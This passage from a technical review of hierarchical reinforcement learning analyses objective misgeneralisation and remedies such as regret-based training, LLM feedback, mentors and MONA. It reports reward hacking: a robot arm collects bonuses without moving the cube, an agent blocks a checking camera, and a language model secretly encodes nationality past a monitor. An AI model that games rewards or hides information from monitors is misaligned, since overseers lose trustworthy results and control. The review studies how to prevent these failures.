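The compressed subgoals described the relative positions of the gripper, cube and target. With extra rewards, this variant eventually matched the flat agent's success rate, but it needed about 500,000 steps, compared with about 200,000 for the flat agent.

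Each evaluation had only 16 episodes, so 0.31 means 5 successes. Even 16 successes out of 16 could come from an agent with a true success rate of about 83%. The table also shows the best of many evaluations, which favours agents whose results fluctuate. The original HIRO's success rate stayed near zero throughout training, which is stronger evidence that it failed than a single score of 0 out of 16.

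The students then trained two agents that differed only in the worker's access to the task reward. In one run, the task reward's weight in the worker's total reward stayed at 0.5, and the agent reached a success rate of 1.00. In the other, they gradually lowered the weight from 0.5 to 0 so that the worker had to rely on the manager's subgoals, and the agent never learned the task. The students concluded that the worker had been learning from the task reward and that the manager contributed little.

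The experiment shows that the worker depended on the task reward. It is weaker evidence that the manager was useless, because the worker might have needed both. The second agent also failed early in training, while it was still receiving part of the task reward, so the weight on it may have been reduced before the worker had learned to grasp anything. A clearer experiment would withdraw the reward only after the agent succeeds reliably, and would add a third run that keeps the task reward but makes the subgoals random.

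The students warn against reading their results as evidence against hierarchical methods in general. PickCube is a short task with essentially one stage and frequent rewards, and a flat agent already does it well, so a manager has little to divide up.

This check also matters for claims about alignment, because the earlier argument that reward hiding discourages long-term aims doesn't apply to a worker that can't learn without the task reward. Designers may give the task reward to one worker and withhold it from others, so a tester should run the check on each worker. In TreasureDash neither option earned the full task reward, but in the maze with the wall one of SOL's five options did.

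### Workers that score without doing the work

In the PickCube project, the students repeatedly changed the rewards to help the hierarchical agent, but it kept finding ways to collect them without moving the cube to the target.

| Reward or penalty | What the arm learned to do |
|---|---|
| A penalty for the cube's distance from the subgoal, but only while the arm holds the cube | Approach the cube and never close the gripper |
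| A continuous reward for getting closer to the cube | Hover just above it |
| A bonus for lifting the cube after grasping it | Lift it slightly and stop |
| A bonus for keeping still near the target | Stop just inside the distance that earns the bonus |

The penalty in the first row was a fix for an earlier version, which penalised the worker for the cube's distance from the subgoal at all times, even when the arm was too far away to touch the cube. The new version applied only while the arm held the cube, so the worker was penalised for grasping it.

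One of their repairs could not be exploited by repetition. It uses a function $\Phi$ that gives every state a number, here high when the arm holds the cube and 0 when it doesn't, and adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Suppose $\Phi$ is 1 while the arm holds the cube. Grasping then earns $\gamma$, and dropping the cube on the next step costs 1, which discounting reduces to $\gamma$. The two cancel, so grasping and dropping the cube over and over earns nothing. The students saw some improvement, but the arm still rarely made contact with the cube, because nothing drew the gripper towards it.

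All these failures are reward hacking, not objective misgeneralisation. They appeared during training, and a video was enough to reveal them. In a longer task, where nobody watches each worker, a subgoal reward could hide the same fault. The tester therefore needs a measure that does not come from the reward, such as the cube's height above the table or its final distance from the target.

Henaff and colleagues tested their options more systematically, recording over 500 episodes how much each option earned on its own reward and on the others'. In ZombieHorde, where an agent has to fight zombies and retreat to heal, the score option gained more points but lost health, while the health option gained fewer points but recovered health. Comparing rewards this way shows whether the workers behave differently from one another. It cannot detect a worker that exploits its own reward, such as an arm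 that is rewarded for getting closer to a cube and just hovers above it, because that worker also scores well.

The recorded games also showed that an option's name can be misleading. In NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, SOL had one option rewarded for score and one for health. At the lowest experience level, the manager chose the health option 96% of the time. The agent stopped seeking out monsters, but it still fought any that attacked it and gained experience that way. This was a sensible strategy, but a supervisor who read only the manager's log would have thought the agent was nearly always resting.

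### Subgoals that are out of reach

A worker can fail because its subgoal was impossible, and some training methods hide this from the manager. *Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to hindsight relabelling, which treats a place the agent reached by accident as if it had been the goal. Relabelling is useful for the worker because if the warehouse robot sets out for bay 4 and gets stuck behind a shelf, it still learns how to reach the shelf.

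Relabelling is less useful for the manager. Afterwards, the record contains a successful command to go to the shelf, although going there achieved nothing. Hwang and colleagues argue that the manager then keeps choosing ineffective subgoals and spreads a task over far too many decisions. The same subgoal can also lead to very different places from one attempt to the next, which makes its value hard to learn.

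In their method the manager gets credit only for subgoals that the worker actually reaches. After each attempt, the method stores one or two of these records:

- If the worker reached the subgoal, the record contains the reward collected on the way, and the episode continues.
- If it did not, the record contains a reward of 0 and the episode ends, so the manager loses everything it could have earned later.
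- If it failed but had passed a waypoint, a second record treats the last waypoint as the subgoal and credits the reward earned up to there.

The method also keeps a map of waypoints and plans the worker's route to each subgoal as the shortest path on that map. If a share $\rho$ of earlier attempts in an area failed, the planner multiplies the length it assigns to a step into that area by $\max(1, c\rho)$. With $c=5$, the value that worked best, a 10% failure rate leaves the length unchanged and a 40% rate doubles it. The robot then takes a detour if there is one, and otherwise still goes through the area.

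Hwang and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated tasks, seven with a four-legged robot in a maze and two with a robot arm, using five random seeds for each. Their plots show higher success rates than seven earlier methods on all nine tasks. In the hardest maze, the robot had to collect two keys before going to the exit. After about 3 million training steps, it did so with only three manager decisions, one for each key and one for the exit. When they put hindsight relabelling back, or replaced the new records with ordinary ones, the agent failed to learn this task at all.

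One of the seven earlier methods plans on a map but has no manager. It did reasonably well in the simpler mazes but failed when the robot needed keys. This is indirect evidence that a manager matters once a task has intermediate stages, though the systems differ in other ways too.

Success rates depend heavily on the test. *Landmark-Guided Subgoal Generation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reported 65.1% success in a maze with sparse rewards, compared with 17.6% for an older method that penalises unreachable subgoals. Both methods often struggled in Hwang and colleagues' mazes, where the goal stays in one place during training. The earlier systems had relied on randomly placed goals to explore.

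Because the goal is fixed, the results also can't show whether the agent looks for the exit or goes to the exit's usual coordinates. Testing this would require moving the exit or the keys after training, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. Hwang and colleagues' main comparison measures the robot's skill at reaching places reliably.

A run logged as three decisions is also harder to supervise than it looks. Each command covers a large part of the run, so a supervisor who approves commands one at a time has only three chances to intervene.

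### Subgoals that don't help

A worker may reach every subgoal without bringing the task any closer to completion. In *RD-HRL* (ICLR 2026), Shan, Liu and colleagues study this problem in agents that learn from recorded data and cannot try things out during training. These agents' managers choose subgoals using a value function, an estimate of future reward. Shan and colleagues argue that this estimate is noisy in situations the data doesn't cover well, and that the noise leads to poor subgoals.

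To see how large the effect could be, suppose a manager compares 100 possible subgoals that all have a true value of 0.5, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, and the manager will pick the subgoal whose value it has overestimated the most. If some subgoals are better than others, these errors can easily lead it to pick a worse one.

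*RD-HRL* addresses this problem by using a separate mechanism to give the manager a more reliable target. This narrows the manager's decision, and the manager then sets the worker's subgoal with that target in view. Shan and colleagues report that this method outperformed existing ones on several benchmarks. Those results concern reaching goals the researchers had specified, so they don't show whether an agent would choose the intended goal over a proxy.

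A tester can check whether subgoals are useful in any simulator that can return to a saved state. The tester saves the state when the manager issues a subgoal and again when the worker reaches it, then starts 100 runs from each. If the agent completes the task no more often and no faster from the later state, reaching the subgoal didn't help. The tester needs to check reachability as well as usefulness, because a manager could make every subgoal useful by always commanding "finish the task", or make every subgoal reachable by always commanding "stay where you are".

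### Keeping the manager and replacing the worker

One hope for hierarchical agents is that a manager's plan will still work when the robot's body changes, so that only the worker needs retraining. The PickCube students tested this by moving their agents to an arm with a weaker and slower gripper.

The flat agent did badly on the new arm at first, but it recovered quickly with further training and levelled off at a reward of about 0.8. The hierarchical agent improved more smoothly and levelled off at about 0.7. When the students transferred only the manager, froze it and trained a new worker, the agent did worst. So a reusable plan was not the main thing the hierarchical agent carried over, which is to be expected because its manager had contributed little on the original arm.

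These tests measure whether skills generalise. The arm changed, but the cube and the target kept the same roles, so no proxy could diverge from the intended objective. A hierarchy that passed such a test would have fewer capability failures, but not necessarily a better goal.

### Thirty billion frames of NetHack

The largest comparisons between hierarchical and flat agents use NetHack, a game in which the player descends through dungeon levels that differ in every game, fights, eats and finds equipment. Successful games take between 10,000 and 100,000 steps. Henaff and colleagues trained each agent on 30 billion frames, which took about two weeks on one graphics processor. Those frames are spread over a very large number of games, so the total measures how much practice the agents had rather than how far ahead they looked.

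The flat agent trained on game score, the flat agent with an added health reward, and the hierarchical agent without option rewards all ended with similar scores. SOL scored significantly higher and was still improving when training stopped. The paper's curves for two other characters in the game show similar results. Henaff and colleagues suggest that the health reward did not help the flat agent because fighting reduces health, so a permanent reward for health discourages fighting. SOL's manager, in their view, avoids this because it can choose the health option only when the agent needs to recover.

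One reason to be careful with this result is that SOL's lead over flat agents is measured by game score. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), including Henaff, reject game score as a measure of progress because an agent can keep raising it by killing weak monsters on the first level.

A longer horizon could also explain part of SOL's advantage, because its published code appears to apply the discount factor once per manager decision, like some of the systems discussed earlier. SOL and the flat agents both used a discount factor of 0.99. If options last 64 steps, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 85% of its weight for SOL's manager and almost none for a flat agent.

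### Exploration or foresight

Matthews and colleagues extended SOL and then tested where its advantage came from. In their system, Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces (HBS), the manager no longer picks one reward for the worker. It picks a weight for each of five rewards, and the worker's reward is the weighted sum

$$r = \rho_1 R_1 + \rho_2 R_2 + \dots + \rho_5 R_5.$$

The five rewards are for revealing new parts of the map, returning to a higher dungeon level, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. The first is also the task reward. Each weight can take three values, so the manager chooses from 243 commands, which makes its log harder to read than SOL's.

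They trained HBS, SOL and two flat agents for 40 billion steps with five random seeds each. HBS learned more slowly at first, overtook the others after about 5 billion steps and finished with the highest score, which is again shown as a curve. It found the entrance to one hard-to-reach branch of the dungeon about twice as often as the next best agent. The ordinary flat agent entered an easier branch in fewer than half of its games, probably because it only ever went down.

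A natural explanation is that the manager looks further ahead. To test this, Matthews and colleagues trained agents for 8 billion steps with different discount factors. They measured the manager's discount factor per elementary step, so it can be compared directly with a flat agent's.

| Discount factor per step | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|
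| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

The flat agent improved steadily as its discount factor rose to 0.9995 and collapsed at higher values, so looking ahead matters in this game. But the manager's discount factor hardly affected HBS. Even with a value close to 0.99, HBS did better than the flat agent did at 0.9995.

Matthews and colleagues also varied the number of rewards from two to five. HBS generally improved with more rewards, while SOL got worse. They suggest that HBS automatically tunes extra rewards during play, and that the gain comes from better exploration: the agent tries more varied behaviour in training and so discovers which behaviour is rewarded.

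The first conclusion, that the manager's foresight is not the main source of the gain, is well supported. It is less clear whether the whole agent lacks foresight, because the worker's discount factor stayed at 0.999 throughout and the worker learned as though it would remain in control for the rest of the game. Lowering the manager's and worker's discount factors together would test this. The players' controls also shorten the task, since a few key presses can make the character rest for 99 turns.

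The case for exploration rests mostly on ruling out other explanations. Revealing the map increases the task reward, so an agent that gets further for any reason will appear to explore more. The flat agents also had less tuning. Matthews and colleagues tried the extra rewards one at a time and all together, because testing all 81 combinations of weights would have taken too much compute, whereas the manager in HBS could adjust its weights throughout every game.

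HBS did better in a game of 50,000 steps with a manager for which distant rewards barely counted. A hierarchical agent's higher score in such a game is therefore no evidence that distant consequences influence its manager's choices, let alone that the right ones do. This matters for claims about alignment over long tasks, because someone might argue that the agent scores higher because its manager takes a distant objective into account, and that it will therefore stick to the intended objective too. Anyone who makes this argument about another agent should repeat the discount test on it, at both levels.

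Better exploration could still reduce or worsen objective misgeneralisation. It might take an agent into distinguishing environments, where training can favour the intended objective, but it might also help the agent find flaws in the reward. Neither NetHack study tests for these effects. A first test could use the two branches of the dungeon. One group of agents would train where the intended item always lies in the deepest area reached so far, and another where it sometimes lies back up the stairs. Researchers could then check which agents look for the item and which only look for unexplored areas.

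## Comparing hierarchy with other fixes

*Minimax regret training* deliberately searches for distinguishing environments, which a hierarchical agent that explores more might enter by chance. Researchers have tested this method and several other fixes directly on objective misgeneralisation, mostly in the mazes and CoinRun levels described earlier, but none of the agents in those tests was hierarchical.

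### Regret, and why average reward neglects rare cases

The *regret* of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\theta$ is the best return that any policy could earn there, minus the return that $\pi$ earns:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose the warehouse robot trains in two environments. In the ordinary one, which makes up 99% of episodes, only the labelled bay is lit. In the distinguishing one, a different bay is lit instead. Each correct delivery earns a reward of 1, and a perfect robot would earn 1 in both. Training has so far produced two candidate policies. One follows lamps, and the other follows labels but misreads 2% of them.

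| Robot | Return in the ordinary environment | Return in the distinguishing environment | Average return in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows lamps | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Follows labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Training on average reward favours the robot that follows lamps. That robot fails every time in the distinguishing environment, but these failures lower its average reward by less than misreading labels lowers the label-following robot's. The label-following robot earns a higher average only if the distinguishing environment makes up more than 2% of episodes.

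Minimax regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G^R(\pi;\Lambda),$$

where $\Lambda$ is any mixture of environments. In practice a second program, called the adversary, selects training environments where the current policy has high regret. Against the lamp-follower, it would select the distinguishing environment every time. The lamp-follower would then earn nothing, and training would favour labels.

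An adversary that selected warehouses for low returns would not work. If a fallen shelf blocked every route, all robots would earn 0, and the adversary would keep choosing that warehouse although no robot could learn anything there. An adversary that selected for high regret would not choose it, because even the best robot would earn 0 and so the regret would be 0. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a low-return adversary in the maze with cheese in the corner. In most settings, the cheese was out of reach in about 80% of the mazes the adversary had stored, compared with 18% of ordinary training mazes. The agents did badly even where the cheese was in its usual place.

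### The guarantee and its conditions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The minimum is 0 because a policy that can observe which environment it is in could, in principle, act perfectly in each one. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore loses at most $\varepsilon$ in any environment, and so in any mixture of them, however common the distinguishing environments become after training.

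The theorem has four conditions:

- The adversary can select every environment that may occur in deployment.
- The reward function is correct in all of them, including the rare ones.
- The policy can observe which environment it is in.
- Training gets close to the minimum, and the adversary finds the worst case. If the adversary falls short of the worst case by $\delta$, the guaranteed loss grows from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon + \delta$.

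The method's main advantage is that a tester doesn't have to guess in advance which features the agent might have learned as a proxy for the goal. The adversary only has to detect that the agent is doing worse than it could.

The third condition is the hardest to meet in long tasks, where agents usually see only part of their surroundings. Suppose some parcels have torn labels and could belong to either of two bays. The robot has to guess, so even the best policy has a largest regret of 0.5. Another policy could then lose 0.5 whenever lamps and labels disagree and still count as optimal, because its largest regret is no higher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the theorem to such cases, but the bound on the loss grows by the amount of this unavoidable regret. They point to a refinement of the method that keeps reducing regret in situations where it can still be avoided.

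### What regret-based training achieved

The experiments compared ordinary training on randomly drawn mazes with two regret-based methods. The simpler one, prioritised level replay, works in three steps.

1. It draws new mazes from the ordinary distribution and estimates the current policy's regret in each.
2. It keeps a store of 4,096 mazes, favouring those with the highest estimates.
3. It trains the policy on mazes from the store and updates their estimates.

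The other method, ACCEL, also makes twelve small random changes to stored mazes, such as adding or removing a wall, and keeps the altered versions with high regret. In the main experiments, these edits could produce variations on a distinguishing maze but could not turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one.

Both methods need an estimate of the best possible return. In practice, this estimate is the highest return the agent has earned in that maze. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also calculated the exact value, which requires already being able to solve the task. In Keys and Chests, their program compared 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each maze.

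| Test | Share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | Every version succeeded at 1%, and some below that |
| Cheese and dish | About 1% | Most versions did better than ordinary training at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded at much lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than ordinary training with the practical estimate |

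ACCEL with exact regret succeeded in all three tests at every share of distinguishing mazes above zero, down to one in 100,000. When the ordinary distribution contained none, the regret-based methods also failed unless their edits could create them. ACCEL succeeded in that case when edits could move the cheese anywhere or change the numbers of keys and chests. Designers therefore have to give the program a way to build distinguishing environments, even if they don't know which ones matter.

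The failure in Keys and Chests matters because the test, like most long tasks, has several stages. An agent seldom earns a high return by luck in a maze with ten keys and three chests. Suppose the best possible return in one maze is 2.9, but the agent has never earned more than 2.0 and now averages 1.9. Its true regret is 1.0, but the practical estimate is 0.1, so the adversary will probably drop the maze. These errors affected ACCEL more than the simpler method because ACCEL's edits gave it more freedom to follow a bad estimate. The problem could well be worse in longer tasks, where good runs are rarer.

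Regret-based training also took about twice as long, 80 minutes per run instead of 40 in the cheese mazes, because estimating regret requires running the policy in extra mazes. The extra time alone doesn't explain the benefit, though. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues continued ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps in the dish test, it still misgeneralised more at the lowest shares than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

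The dish's extra input channels partly explain the dish result. With one channel for each object, all the methods were fairly robust. Adding channels for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to fail, but hardly affected the regret-based methods. This suggests that these methods can counteract a network's bias toward a conspicuous feature.

Regret-based training changes which environments an agent trains in, and leaves the agent's structure alone. Designers could use it with a hierarchical agent too.

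### Information from outside the reward

Three other fixes add information that the training reward doesn't contain, drawn from a language model, an expert or a person's choice between two pictures.

In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to supervise the mouse in the first of Langosco and colleagues' mazes. They first trained the mouse for 50 million steps with the cheese in a region near the upper right corner. They then gave GPT-4 300 of the mouse's runs and asked how the training might mislead it. In 80% of the queries, GPT-4's response identified that the cheese was correlated with its location.

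The researchers then ran the mouse in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, without letting it learn from these runs. GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of runs and chose the better one in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model to imitate GPT-4's choices, then used it to reward the mouse during another 25 million steps of training in the original mazes.

The researchers tried ten region sizes. The mouse scored higher than an ordinary agent for seven of them and the same for the other three. It gained nothing when the cheese was always exactly in the corner, because those training mazes gave the reward model no chance to penalise going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

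GPT-4 solved only 10% of a set of mazes, but it judged correctly whether a given path reached the cheese in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. A supervisor may therefore be useful even if it cannot do the task. It is less clear whether GPT-4 would find an unknown proxy. In one published example, it listed eight possible problems. The researchers had chosen a test with a known proxy, and they acted only on the problem about the cheese's location.

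In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask for help rather than changing its goal. They trained one CoinRun agent with the coin always at the end of the level, and a second, the expert, with the coin in random places. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the expert chose its next action. They tried several triggers for asking, including the agent's uncertainty about which action to take and a program that detects unusual images.

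The agent collected more coins with every method than it did without help. But asking for help just as often at random moments clearly beat the methods based on uncertainty and roughly matched the best of those based on unusual observations. An agent with the wrong goal isn't necessarily uncertain. This one ran confidently past the coin and asked for help mostly at the far wall, when it was too late.

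Trinh and colleagues trained two ideal helpers directly on the altered levels to find out what the agent's network had encoded. One received the game image and called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present, and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and called the expert less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to call the expert near ledges, where many of the coins lay. The agent's features apparently did not represent the coin, so no trigger based on them could have responded to it.

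These results come from one agent on 1,000 levels. Asking for help could also burden the supervisor in a long task, because an agent that asks in 5% of steps would interrupt 500 times in a 10,000-step run. Still, regret-based training cannot work when no distinguishing environment is available before deployment, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention asking for help as an alternative in that case.

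*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that proposes several goals and lets a person choose one. The agent trained on ordinary levels and then explored, without reward, 50 levels with the coin in random places. The method produced two reward functions that both fitted the training data, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end of the level. A person saw one picture for each function and picked the coin. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the altered levels, with the chosen function as its reward.

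| Agent | Levels in which it reached the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| New method, pursuing the average of the two goals | 65.42% |
| New method, after the person's choice | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last figure as a more than fourfold improvement, because the new agent beat random rightward movement by 16.2 percentage points and the ordinary agent beat it by only 3.6. The gain is smaller when measured by failures. The new agent missed the coin in 28.30% of levels and the ordinary agent in 40.87%, a reduction of about 31%. Some of the remaining misses may be capability failures, but the result falls short of the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem.

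Asking a person to choose between candidate goals is still a good idea, because a single answer can resolve an ambiguity that millions of ordinary episodes leave unresolved. It depends on having the right goal among the candidates and on exploring the new environment before deployment. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

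In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) address a different failure. They define *multi-step reward hacking* as an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, all of them necessary. For example, an agent might block a camera that checks its work and then collect a reward it hasn't earned.

Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because later reward strengthens the earlier actions that made it possible. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on what it earns at that step:

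$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{\pi}\left(r^I(s,\pi(s)) + r^A(s,\pi(s))\right).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a model or a written rule, but its approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. If the overseer sees no good reason to block the camera, any later reward from blocking it cannot make up for the lack of approval.

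Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings.

| Setting | Multi-step reward hack | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| A language model writes tests, then a program that has to pass them | Write correct tests that are trivially easy to pass | Write varied tests that represent the problem |
| A language model rewrites a loan application, then decides on it, while a monitor looks for references to nationality | Encode the nationality secretly and use it in the decision | Leave nationality out of both steps |
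| An agent moves blocks in a small grid, watched by a camera | Block the camera and score twice | Score with one block |

Ordinary training produced the hack in each setting, and MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues ran the coding setting with ten random seeds per method. In that setting, the ordinary agents earned high reward in training but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agents earned less reward but did better on those tests. Even noisy approval could work well, but multi-step hacking could return when the approval depended on outcomes.

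The language-model tasks had only two steps each, so they provide little evidence about long runs. The grid allowed longer sequences but was much simpler.

MONA's drawback is that the agent has no incentive to learn a good strategy if the overseer fails to foresee its value. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was still limited. They see it as preparation for agents whose plans people cannot evaluate.

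A worker in a hierarchy looks similar because it also learns over a short span and takes its direction from something else, but the source of that direction is different.

| | MONA | Manager and worker, as in HIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Source of long-term direction | The overseer's approval of each action | A manager trained on task reward |
| Effect of later rewards on earlier decisions | None | They strengthen the manager's earlier subgoals |
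| A hack spread over many steps | Training gives no incentive to set it up | The manager can learn it, and the worker can carry it out |
| Main limitation | The agent may miss good plans the overseer doesn't foresee | The manager's plans may be good or bad in ways nobody foresees |

In the camera setting, a HIRO manager could learn to send the worker to block the camera and then to deliver two blocks. Giving the worker a narrow task wouldn't prevent this. A designer could combine the two methods by training the manager only on an overseer's approval of each subgoal. Subgoals that cover more steps would give the overseer fewer decisions to approve, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that a very long or consequential step is very hard to evaluate.

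MONA targets reward hacking and does not remove the cause of objective misgeneralisation. If the correct bay is always lit in training, the overseer will approve the same moves whether the robot follows the labels or the lamps. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, so an agent might still pursue them for some other reason.

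### Direct evidence about hierarchy

None of the hierarchical studies discussed so far trained hierarchical and flat agents on the same task, with a proxy that coincided with the intended objective, and then tested them where the proxy and the objective differed. Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, but the agent couldn't see that it had moved, and the NetHack studies measured performance. Someone may have run such a test, but anyone who claims that hierarchy reduces objective misgeneralisation should be able to cite one.

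*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues in favour of hierarchy for agents that propose their own targets and evaluate them with an estimator. An estimator that made fewer errors about which targets are feasible would, on this argument, reduce capability failures. It would also reduce objective misgeneralisation, because the agent would favour problematic targets less often. The research was not designed around the distinction between these two kinds of failure.

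The argument is plausible for targets that the agent cannot reach, but a proxy is usually reachable. In the cheese maze, the mouse can reach the corner, so an estimator that checks only feasibility would not reject the corner as a target.

### A fair comparison

If a hierarchical agent with human-written subgoals does better than a plain flat agent, the reason could be the hierarchy's structure or the information in the subgoals. Separating these explanations requires comparing four kinds of agent.

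| Agent | Has a manager and a worker | Receives human information |
|---|---|---|
| Plain flat agent | No | No |
| Hierarchy with learned subgoals | Yes | No |
| Hierarchy with human-written subgoals | Yes | Yes |
| Informed flat agent | No | The same |

Comparing the hierarchy that learns its subgoals with the plain flat agent measures the effect of structure alone. The informed flat agent shows what the information achieves without a hierarchy. If this agent does as well as the hierarchy with written subgoals, there is no evidence that the hierarchy helped.

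Keys and Chests would be a good test because it has stages for a manager to organise. Researchers could write two subgoals, "fetch a key" and "open a chest", and a rule for choosing which comes next. Both informed agents would observe the chosen subgoal and earn the same bonus for completing it. Rewarding the flat agent for every key would make the comparison unfair, because it would encourage that agent to collect spares. The rule must also leave the agents something to learn, so it should not include an instruction to stop collecting keys once there is one for every chest.

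Several other things need to be equal:

- **Training data.** All agents train in the same mazes for the same number of elementary steps. Counting the manager's decisions instead would give the hierarchies far more experience.
- **Compute.** A hierarchy trains two policies, so the flat agents should also get a version with a larger network or longer training that uses as much compute.
- **Horizon.** A reward 100 steps away has the same weight for the plain flat agent as for a manager.
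- **Tuning.** The researchers try equally many settings for each kind of agent.

They also have to decide beforehand when an agent counts as misgeneralising. One possible rule is that an agent misgeneralises if it opens at least 90% of the reachable chests in ordinary mazes but collects more than five keys on average in test mazes with ten keys and three chests. An agent that opens fewer than 90% of the reachable chests in ordinary mazes counts as a capability failure and stays in the total. Otherwise, a method that mostly produced incompetent agents might appear to reduce misgeneralisation.

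A fifth group, flat agents with regret-based training, would show whether a designer should bother with hierarchy at all when another fix is available.

### Counting agents, not episodes

The unit to count when comparing training methods is the trained agent. Armstrong and colleagues tested an agent on 50,000 levels, enough to estimate that agent's success rate to within about 0.4 percentage points. But another agent trained by the same procedure might behave differently, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek found when they changed only the random seed. Testing the same agent for more episodes therefore cannot show how often a training method produces an agent with the wrong goal.

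Suppose 50% of flat agents misgeneralise, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 30%. With a two-sided significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, the standard formula for the number of agents in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Here $p_1 = 0.5$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and their average is $\bar p = 0.4$, so

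$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{0.48} + 0.84\sqrt{0.46}\right)^2}{0.2^2} = \frac{(1.358+0.570)^2}{0.04} \approx 92.9.$$

Each group therefore needs 93 agents, and four groups need 372. If the study makes two main comparisons, and so tests each at the 2.5% level, it needs 113 agents per group, or 452 in all.

Training many agents is feasible in a small maze. A flat agent in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of Keys and Chests takes about an hour to train on one graphics processor, and their main experiments used 1,200 processor hours. They used about eight random seeds per setting, which is reasonable for comparing average returns but far too few for comparing rates of misgeneralisation. With eight agents per group, even a fall from four misgeneralising agents to none would not be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.08).

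The required number depends heavily on how common the failure is.

| Fall in the share of misgeneralising agents | Agents per group |
|---|---|
| From 50% to 10% | 20 |
| From 50% to 30% | 93 |
| From 5% to 3% | About 1,500 |

A pilot should therefore find a share of distinguishing mazes at which about half of the flat agents misgeneralise, and the main study should use that share. A fix that works at that share may not work as well where misgeneralisation is rare, but testing it where only 5% of agents fail would mean training thousands of them.
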